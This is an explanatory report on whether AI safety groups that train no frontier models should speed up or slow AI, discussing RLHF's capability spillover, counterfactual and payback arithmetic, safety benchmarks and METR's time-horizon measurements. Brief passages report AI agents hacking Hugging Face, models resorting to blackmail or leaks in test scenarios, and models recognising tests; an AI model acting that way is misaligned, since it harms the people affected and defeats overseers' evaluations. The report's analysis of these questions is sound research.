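# Whether safety organisations that build no frontier models should speed up or slow down AI

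## The organisations, the question and the terms

Frontier models are general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached at the time. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In this report, "laboratories" means these companies, and "outside safety organisations" means the many charities, research groups and campaigns that exist to reduce risks from AI but train no frontier models. Frontier models are the systems that concern outside safety organisations most, but these organisations disagree about whether to help the laboratories move faster, try to slow them down, or take care to do neither. They also disagree about whether their choice matters much, given that the laboratories set the pace.

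Their work varies. Epoch AI publishes tests of AI ability and data on how fast that ability grows. EleutherAI builds tools, including open models that anyone can download and study. BlueDot Impact trains people who want to work on AI safety. Apollo Research tests the laboratories' models for behaviour such as deception. The Future of Life Institute campaigns, and it now pays online creators to cover the industry's "race-to-replace" and the risk of losing control of AI, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Some groups do several of these things. Redwood Research develops safety methods, and its chief scientist also helped to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In this report, an infrastructure project is a shared tool, dataset, open model, test suite or institution that a group produces and others use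 for safety work.

People in these organisations broadly agree that AI could do very great harm, but they disagree about what extra time would achieve. One dispute is whether safety researchers need stronger models to learn anything useful. In *Slow down AI*, a set of working notes, Andy Matuschak suggests that a slowdown might do more good later, because alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend) may be easier to study in systems closer to the dangerous kind. He thinks this is probably true of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. But he also observes that researchers who study the inner workings of models have made much of their progress on very small ones. Another dispute is about rivals, because if one laboratory slows down, a less careful one may take its place.

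### The size of the two sides

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build most of the data centres on which frontier AI depends. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their capital spending at over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier, with forecasts of $720–740 billion for the full year. These figures include computing for ordinary cloud customers, so they overstate what goes into frontier models. Manifund's estimates of 2026 giving by thirteen AI safety funders add up to about $1.85 billion, with some money counted twice. The four companies spend that much in less than a day. More than half of the giving comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion on course for 2026. Another $250 million is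 an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in a laboratory. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted about 1,100 full-time safety workers, 600 of them technical, up from 400 workers in 2022. That count includes safety teams inside the laboratories, though one reader argued from past corrections that it might miss a third to a half of the field. Safety staff seem to be scarce inside the laboratories too. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, likened the companies' investment in such roles to a rounding error. Meanwhile, capability has advanced fast enough that the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants has shortened their forecast for transformative AI, and now thinks it may arrive within a few years.

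Outside groups could affect the speed of AI development even though the four companies outspend them by roughly 400 to 1, because ideas cost very little to copy. If an outside group published a method that made the companies' spending 1% more productive, the gain would be worth about $7 billion a year, several times the outside field's whole budget. Finding out whether any outside group has had an effect of that kind requires looking at cases.

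### Five channels

An organisation that trains no frontier model can change the pace of those who do in at least five ways:

- Ideas. Safety researchers helped to develop RLHF, and the laboratories then used it to turn raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for. How much time this saved the laboratories is in dispute.
- Tools. EleutherAI publishes free software for running standard tests on language models. A safety researcher can use it to look for dangerous abilities, and a laboratory engineer can use it to choose between two training methods.
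- Investors' attention. METR, a non-profit research group, publishes a graph of models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A legislator may take a steep curve as a warning, and an investor may take it as a reason to buy.
- People. BlueDot Impact offers grants of up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Anyone who enters the field this way and later takes a capability job at a laboratory adds to its speed. People also move in the other direction: Coefficient Giving has launched a programme to fund founders of new safety organisations, and it sees laboratory staff as especially promising candidates.
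- Rules and agreements. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office need outside expertise to carry out their basic duties, as Founders Pledge reports. If a regulator requires a test before release, the people who design the test affect the release date.

### Counterfactual impact and payback

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation's action. Suppose an outside group publishes a training method on 1 January that makes frontier research 2% faster, and a laboratory would have found the same method on 1 April. The laboratories may use it for years, but the group is responsible only for the three months in which they would otherwise have lacked it. The group has therefore added 2% of 90 days, or a little under two days of extra progress. If nobody else would have found the method for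 two years, the figure would be about fifteen days.

Slower progress later may offset some of that speed-up. The laboratories have taken an easy gain early, so the gains left in the spring are harder to get, and progress then is slower than it would have been. Payback is the part of a speed-up today that this later slowdown offsets.

The same arithmetic applies to benefits, which people who invoke it sometimes overlook. If others would also have discovered the method's safety uses by April, the group has brought those forward by only three months. "Someone else would have done it" is therefore a good defence of a project only when others would have done the capability half of the work but not the safety half. That is plausible in some fields, because laboratories have an obvious commercial motive to find better training methods and a weaker one to study failures that would appear only in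 much stronger systems than they now sell.

### Spillovers, differential development and overhang

A capability spillover is a speed-up of AI capabilities that results from safety work. Many writers call this a "capabilities externality". Progress in safety and progress in capabilities are hard to separate. The textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of a more capable language model, which is better at avoiding harmful answers but whose stronger reasoning may also make it better at deceiving people.

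*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) lists other ways alignment work can backfire besides advancing capabilities more than safeguards. It may give people a false sense of security, so that they drop other precautions. It may also move a system into a "dangerous valley", where the system is safe enough for its developer's purposes but much of the remaining risk falls on everyone else. In that case, a safety improvement could bring a release forward without making the model more capable.

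Differential technology development is the attempt to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of changing the pace of everything. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which described it as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". Bostrom thought that a feasible technology with large commercial potential probably can't be stopped, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thought people can affect how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He argued, for example, that vaccines and protective gear should be developed before biological weapons spread. He counted work that helped attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country did it and gained a lead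 over its adversaries.

Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) restated the idea in *Differential technology development*, using climate policy as their model. Low-emission technologies reduce harm by replacing dirtier ones, and they help more the sooner they arrive. The paper distinguishes three kinds of protective technology: those that defend against a harm, those that make the risky technology itself safer, and those that substitute for it. The approach has two conditions, that someone can foresee what a technology will do and that someone can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. They seem to have grown more cautious, since the original working paper proposed a "principle" and the revised version offers one lens among several. For AI, the first condition is harder to meet, because the same research can be protective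 when one laboratory uses it and improve a product when another does.

An overhang is capability that someone could reach quickly and cheaply by using available computing power or known methods that are not yet in use. It is the main technical objection to slowing down. Matuschak points out that hardware and algorithms keep improving even if training slows, which makes it easier for a defector to train a powerful model and could produce a sudden jump if governments lift a ban. Suppose the price of computing halves every year and the laboratories stop large training runs for two years. When they resume, the same budget buys four times as much computing, and they might make in one step an advance that would otherwise have taken several. The seriousness of the problem depends on what the rules restrict. A limit on building data centres would leave a smaller overhang than a limit on training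 alone.

### Four policies

An outside safety organisation can take any of four attitudes to the speed of AI development. Some organisations combine them, for instance by guarding their own research while supporting legal limits on everyone's research.

A safety organisation can accelerate AI on purpose. Bostrom gave a reason to do so in the same 2002 paper, where he listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any human, among the technologies to accelerate. He wrote that its dangers are ones "that we will have to face at some point no matter what", and that having it early would help with other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. People worried about overhang have another reason, since steady progress now leaves less room for a jump later. But having to face the dangers at some point doesn't mean we should face them early. If safety knowledge grows in the meantime,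 facing them later is safer, and Bostrom's argument needs the other threats to be large enough to outweigh that. Some funders support both acceleration and safety research. Manifund describes Schmidt Sciences as funding safety research but focusing more on accelerating AI capabilities and on beneficial AI in a broad sense.

A safety organisation can ignore its effects on speed and choose projects for their safety value alone. The case for this is that the effects are small and the laboratories would make the same advances anyway. A group that vets every result for possible commercial use also loses time and gives up good projects. Bostrom made a general version of the argument that the advances would happen anyway in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which *Differential technological development* quotes. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that, unless research effectively stops,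 people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology allows. But the conjecture leaves open which technology comes first, so on its own it doesn't justify ignoring timing.

Avoiding spillovers is the more cautious course. A group that exists to reduce risk should not shorten the time available for reducing it, and it can often avoid doing so without giving up much, by picking topics with little commercial use or by sharing sensitive results with fewer people. *Safety and General Capabilities* similarly advises researchers to watch the side effects of their work and to favour projects that advance safety more than capability. However, restricting who sees the results may also keep them from other safety researchers.

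Finally, an organisation can actively try to slow the laboratories. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* starts from the idea that if people fear someone will build a machine that destroys humanity, they should consider preventing anyone from building it. Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, includes speed limits, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities. A milder version is pacing, which means setting the speed of frontier development, and slowing it if necessary, so that safety work can keep up. Calls for a pause grew in 2026 after well-publicised failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* argues for slowing progress instead of halting it.

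A reply to *We can prevent progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the main condition for a slowdown in AI to help, which is that safety research must not slow down too. It adds that government red tape might well slow safety research more. Suppose dangerous models are three years away and adequate safety methods are four. If both kinds of work slow to half speed, the models take six years and the safety methods eight, so the danger still arrives first. If only capability work slows, the safety methods are ready two years before the models. The condition is probably too strict, though, because some protective work does not depend on the laboratories' pace. Legislatures and treaty negotiators keep their own schedules, so slowing both kinds of research equally would still give them three more years.

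## Training from human feedback and the size of a safety group's effect

Researchers who worried about the dangers of AI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. The debate over RLHF produced the clearest available estimates of how much a piece of safety research advanced AI capabilities. These researchers worked inside a laboratory, not at an outside safety organisation, but an outside group faces the same calculation when it decides whether to publish a method.

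### From safety project to product

In RLHF, people compare or score a model's answers. Developers use these ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. They then train the first model by trial and error to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use a reward model because the first model gives more answers during training than people could ever rate.

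Paul Christiano, who led much of the work, gave his account of it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. Most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before then thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they took little interest in what would go wrong if the method worked. Christiano expected serious problems, because people can't reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand, and because a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted a working version so that researchers could study such failures and try remedies, such as having AI systems help the human judges.

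Christiano considered starting with simulated ratings, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him to use real ones. The first project went surprisingly well. An early attempt with language models in the same year did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which completed its first language-model project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe led the work to put it into production. Christiano left at the start of 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT.

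OpenAI published the resulting model, InstructGPT, in early 2022. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a note written at the time, recommended it even to people who cared only about capabilities, because a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) performed as well as one with 175 billion. The test measured how much people liked the answers, so the small model had not gained the large one's knowledge, but whether people like the answers matters a good deal to a company selling them.

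### A few days or $10 billion

Critics of RLHF research argue that it made AI more profitable, which hastened progress towards dangerous systems. Christiano replied that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that safety researchers were too few, and too little focused on speeding up AI, to account for much of the total progress. In a footnote added to his post much later, he guessed that his work in 2017–2020 made him one of the hundred people who most accelerated AI, but not one of the top ten. He estimated that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, perhaps bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. They cover his early work on training language models as well as RLHF, and he called them wild guesses.

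Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Christiano was badly underestimating the effect. In a comment on the post, he argued that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He put this at the equivalent of about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano objected that GPT-3, better chips and Google's own decisions had also driven investment, and that crediting each of them on this scale would soon account for more investment than there had been. He also thought ChatGPT had mainly shown the public how good language models already were, which people would have learned anyway by the release of GPT-4.

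Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared assumptions. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion was a rise of 2–5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that. He guessed that it would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, by a week or two, or by less than a week if the extra money came in a single year. Habryka's estimate was higher because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into AGI, so each dollar would have three to five times the effect. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race.

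| Whose estimate | What it covers | Time brought forward |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Half of Habryka's figure | RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | 4–8 weeks |

Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Total investment is also uncertain. Another commenter on the same post thought the major companies would spend nearer $50 billion in 2023, which would make $10 billion a rise of 20%. But even the highest estimate in the table is under four months, and it is for one of the most successful consumer products ever released. Few safety organisations that build no frontier models will contribute to anything on that scale, so most of them have probably moved the date by much less.

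### Would others have done it soon?

The size of the spillover depends heavily on how long the laboratories would have gone without RLHF. Christiano thought someone was certain to develop it eventually. He pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models after GPT-3, and in Christiano's view would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka rejected the example because he thought Schulman was also motivated by safety. He noted that no other capability-focused laboratory except Anthropic had set up RLHF, and that Anthropic's staff came largely from the same group at OpenAI. He also mentioned the delay between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which he put at a year and a half but which was actually about two and a half.

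They also disagreed about how much RLHF improved the models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest difference between the two. A commenter who worked with these models most days had noticed a bigger improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002. But text-davinci-002 had learned partly from answers that human reviewers rated highest, so comparing it with its successor tests only the reinforcement-learning step and understates how much human feedback contributed overall.

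Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023 and seemed to offer a better test. Relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, Habryka concluded that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. But one commenter replied that poor training in general was to blame, since Sydney repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF had not. Another suggested that RLHF improves good answers only modestly and does more to prevent bad ones. That seems to me a plausible reading of both comparisons, and it would make RLHF commercially important even if average quality hardly changed.

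This evidence doesn't settle how long the delay would have been or who counts as "others". If the next person to develop RLHF would have been another safety researcher, each of them could truthfully say that the work would have happened anyway, even if the safety community as a whole had brought it forward by years. An outside organisation that uses this defence should therefore count only people who would have done the work for reasons other than safety.

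The benefits of doing the work early shrink in the same way. Christiano wanted RLHF early so that researchers could move on to harder problems, and he expected some of the follow-up methods to work on fairly small models. He later admitted he had been wrong about the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred. In the comments he called this the most compelling argument against the work's value, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on methods suited to smaller models in the meantime.

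A second example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason step by step before it answers. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, claims that players of the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for years before it spread, and that this delay drastically slowed progress. Christiano replied that the delay had almost no effect because the trick became popular once models were good enough to benefit from it. He also doubted that training models to reason this way had added much. Laboratories have since built their leading models around such training, so he was wrong about its value, but he may still have been right about the delay.

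### A formula for the whole field

In a comment on the Conjecture post, Christiano offered a way to estimate the spillover from safety research in general. He divided the harm from the spillover by the benefit of the safety work:

spillover cost ÷ safety benefit = A × B × C

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. Christiano used 1–10%.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities when they ignore spillovers, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
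- C is the harm from advancing capabilities by a month, divided by the benefit of advancing safety research by a month. He used 10, on the view that much other useful preparation also loses a month.

Suppose a month of work by safety researchers advances safety by one month and capabilities by about A × B months, and each month of capabilities progress does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. The harm from this spillover then cancels about A × B × C of the benefit. If B is 0.1 and C is 10, that is about 1% of the benefit when A is 1%, and 10% when A is 10%.

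Christiano thought the true figure was near the bottom of this range, because computing power, experience with products and newly trained staff also shorten timelines, and research accounts for less than 30% of the total. He also guessed that giving up 30% of possible safety topics to avoid spillovers would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety work by 30%, because researchers would crowd into the topics that remained.

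But Christiano acknowledged that many people in the safety community believe B is much higher. If B is 100%, meaning that safety researchers speed up capabilities as much as if they were trying to, the spillover cancels 10–100% of the benefit. If B is 1,000%, or ten times as much, the harm is between one and ten times the benefit, and the average safety project does net harm unless A is at the very bottom of its range. Christiano reported that people often have a figure like 1,000% in mind for good alignment work. They may reason that safety researchers have unusual ideas, a few of which turn out to be very useful.

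RLHF is some evidence for this. If Christiano was among the hundred people who most accelerated AI, his work did more for capabilities than the average capability researcher's, which implies a B above 100%. Some of that work was deliberate training of language models, so the incidental part of its effect was smaller. A few such cases could still account for most of the average. If 98 of 100 projects have a B of 10% and the other two have a B of 1,000%, the average is about 30%, and most of the spillover comes from those two. An organisation would then do better to look for those two than to apply the same caution to all 100.

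### What safety benchmarks can show about B

There is little direct evidence about B. In the nearest large study, *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether the models that score well on safety benchmarks (standard tests) are simply the more capable ones. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score by combining twelve ordinary benchmarks into the single measure that best separated the models, which captured about 71% of the variation in their results. They then correlated the models' ranking on each safety benchmark with their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

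| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions back | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

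Scores on about half of the benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability. A company could improve these scores by training a larger model and then present the gain as safety progress. The study's term for this is "safetywashing". The result for MT-Bench is the most relevant to RLHF, because RLHF trains models to give answers that people prefer.

The study shows that more capable models get better safety scores, whereas B concerns whether safety work makes models more capable, so "about half" is not an estimate of B. If researchers found a way to reduce misconceptions that helped with nothing else, TruthfulQA would still correlate with capability across models. Conversely, a defence against jailbreaks might leave a model's ability unchanged but allow a company to release a product it would otherwise have held back. The study does give reason to be suspicious of a safety project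 whose only goal is a higher score on a test such as MT-Bench.

Later work makes a single figure for B look less useful. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests meant to measure the same safety property often ranked models differently. One popular test of social bias correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous tools, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and general capability.

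The choice of metric also matters, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. One of their tests asks models to judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Overall accuracy correlated at 0.71 with scores on a standard knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that models correctly passed correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when the team had tested nine models, and it fell as they added more. In a separate test with fictional scenarios, more knowledgeable models were somewhat more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks.

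*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for safety projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a threshold. For the reasons above, the fund would reject some harmless projects and accept some that speed up releases. A better test would apply each safety method to the same model, measure how the model's capabilities change, and track whether laboratories adopt the method in products.

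### Whether small early gains compound

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* makes a different case for caution, arguing that AI progress is roughly exponential for now, so a small push today grows into a large one later and brings the first lethal system forward by much more than anyone would expect. The post illustrates this with two curves, one starting slightly above the other and reaching the danger level much earlier.

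Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that the "small" push in the graph moved AI ahead by between a third and a half of the time left until catastrophe. To have that effect, a single group would have to match what everyone else combined achieves in that time. He added that compounding makes no difference if capability grows in proportion to its current level, because the push then moves AI ahead only by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress now.

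This is true of any growth whose rate depends only on the current level. Suppose that AI is at level 100 today, a discovery lifts it to 105 at once, and systems become dangerous at level 10,000. The discovery saves the time the field would have taken to climb from 100 to 105. The climb from 105 to 10,000 takes as long as it would have anyway, so the time saved is the same wherever the danger level is. A commenter on the post wondered whether compounding might matter if growth were faster than exponential, but the same reasoning applies.

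If capability doubles every seven months, a 5% gain saves 7 × log₂(1.05) months, or about 15 days. If capability doubles every four months, the same gain saves about nine days, because a faster field would have reached the same level sooner.

The Conjecture side gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows at 20% a year and is worth far more after ten years. It would then be worth about $12.4 billion. But if the whole field starts at $200 billion and grows at the same rate, the extra money stays at 1% of the total and puts the field about 20 days ahead throughout.

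The result fails if the discovery also raises the growth rate. Suppose that dangerous systems are 42 months away and a successful product attracts enough new companies and investors to make progress 2% faster from then on. The systems would arrive about 25 days sooner, on top of any one-off gain. If they were 84 months away, they would arrive about 50 days sooner, so an earlier push has a larger effect in this case. Habryka worried about ChatGPT partly for this reason, since he thought it had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race. Nobody knows how much of today's spending on data centres would have come later, or not at all, without ChatGPT.

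### When lost time comes back

The time saved can also be smaller than in Shah's calculation, because progress depends on building chip factories and data centres and training people, all of which take time. Christiano thought it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring dangerous systems forward by only half a year. In that case, people would lose a year of preparation now and get half a year back later.

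Later time may also be worth more than time now. In his comment, Christiano argued that researchers can study the dangerous failures better once systems begin to show them, and that governments and funders will take more interest as the risks become more immediate. If p is the fraction of lost time regained later, and v is the value of later time relative to present time, the speed-up does net good when p × v is greater than 1. For example, if a year is lost now, half a year is regained later, and later time is worth twice as much, the speed-up breaks even.

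Small changes in either guess reverse the answer. For acceleration to be justified, later time must be worth more than five times as much as present time if the payback is 0.2, but only slightly more if it is 0.9. Christiano thought that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe, which would justify acceleration even at a payback of just over 0.1. Yet he did not favour acceleration in 2023, because he thought that faster progress had probably changed from good to bad around the time of GPT-3. He conceded that he might look back and think faster progress had still been good in 2023. Conjecture, in its reply, put the change nearer to GPT-2.

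There is little evidence about payback, and some of it suggests that the effect is small. A researcher at AI Impacts reported in the same discussion that the group had looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and found no sign that large advances slowed later progress. If that is right, payback may be close to zero. The researcher stressed that the analysis was unpublished, with limited data and no rigorous statistics. Payback probably also varies by type of work. Christiano expected it to be high for ideas like RLHF, which laboratories could adopt quickly once they noticed the need. It would be much lower for an idea that nobody else would have found for a decade.

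Conjecture's post also objects that if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration, the accelerations would quickly add up. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a day is too little to matter. The field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022, and if each had brought dangerous AI forward by one day, together they would have brought it forward by more than a year. But the benefits of their work add up too, so the objection does not show that the work does net harm. Christiano's formula already accounts for this accumulation, because A counts every safety researcher. The formula also implies that spillovers deserve more attention as the safety field grows relative to the rest of AI research.

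The post argues that nobody should advance capabilities for the sake of safety without an overwhelming case, partly because money and prestige encourage people to find excuses. Shah doubted that this described safety researchers, who in his experience felt more social pressure to avoid capability work than to do it. The post's more convincing argument is that any single group can act without the agreement of the others. If ten groups each judge whether to publish a risky method, the most optimistic one can publish it even if the other nine object.

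### The cost of holding back

Secrecy also has drawbacks. The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that safety researchers have become so afraid of speeding up AI that they avoid promising topics and stop sharing results. It cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an outside safety organisation that decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default. The institute feared that its way of thinking would spread through other safety researchers to OpenAI and speed up capabilities there. Someone involved later said that the group had lacked the evidence for this fear and should have shared more.

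A reply to the essay suggests a rule for ideas that anyone building AGI would have to discover anyway. A researcher can keep such an idea private while continuing to think about it, then publish the safety work that depends on it once someone else has announced the idea. This delays safety research only briefly if others announce the idea soon. If they take years, the delay is longer, but publishing early would also have sped up AI by more. The rule works less well for a method like RLHF, which researchers could study properly only by building it and trying it on real models.

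## METR and the publication of capability trends

Safety groups that only measure AI also have to choose whether to publish their findings. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit with about 30 staff in Berkeley, California. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside another safety non-profit, and became independent in 2023. METR studies whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe by acting on their own, and its chart of models' time horizons is now widely known outside the safety field. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, most of METR's money comes from private philanthropies, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash. Measuring a model does not improve it, so METR's chart can speed up AI mainly by changing what other people believe or aim for.

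### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long its test tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own checks of the task.

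The METR researcher David Rein described some of the tasks in an AXRP podcast interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a small table of data takes an experienced person a few minutes. One of the hardest tasks, repairing a language model after someone has scrambled the numbers it uses to represent words, takes an engineer about eight hours.

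METR then gives the tasks to a model, along with software that lets it run code and use other tools. The model attempts each task six times, and staff check suspicious attempts for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If b is 1 and h is four hours, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour.

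The hours in a four-hour horizon measure how long a task takes humans, though people often take the figure to mean that a model can work alone for four hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human testers are also new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for someone who knows the project. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of roughly GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

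### The trend and the latest readings

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, compared with about 17 when it doubles every 89 days. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

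| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added to the chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The recent figures are very uncertain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to show where its limit was. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR now warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable. METR also had human timings for only five of its 31 longest tasks.

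One of the main developers of the method writes in a note on METR's website that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is three and a half hours or six and a half. He has more faith in the long-run trend, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate timing errors hardly change the slope. But a colleague has pointed out to him that a consistent error in the estimated length of the longest tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. There is therefore good evidence of rapid growth, but weaker evidence that its speed has recently changed.

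Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they are contrived and that METR drew its human testers from a small, biased sample of its peers. METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, since a computer can score them and they involve no colleagues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. With b at 1, METR's formula would predict a success rate of about 84% on three-hour tasks for a model with a 16-hour horizon. The comparison is rough, because the models and the ways of judging success differ. Still, it supports Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. But OpenAI's success rate on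 this kind of task was also rising quickly, having been 23% in March.

METR has since tried to measure less clearly defined work. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a tight budget and a test of reasoning about concepts. In November it published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

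### Christiano's case for publishing

METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, was more secretive. When it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in August 2023, it left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had tested, which were models connected to tools and set to pursue a goal over many steps. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano argued that the team should eventually share much more, including small improvements in agent design that it could not separate from its results. He wrote only for himself, but he had helped to set the project up and so was not a neutral judge.

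Christiano thought ignorance about capabilities could be dangerous in several ways. A company that underestimates its models may not protect them against theft. Even a company that tries to be careful may wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use, and so trust the results of a test that the model recognised. Governments react mainly to what AI can visibly do, so good measurements might lead them to regulate sooner, without a disaster to prompt them. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

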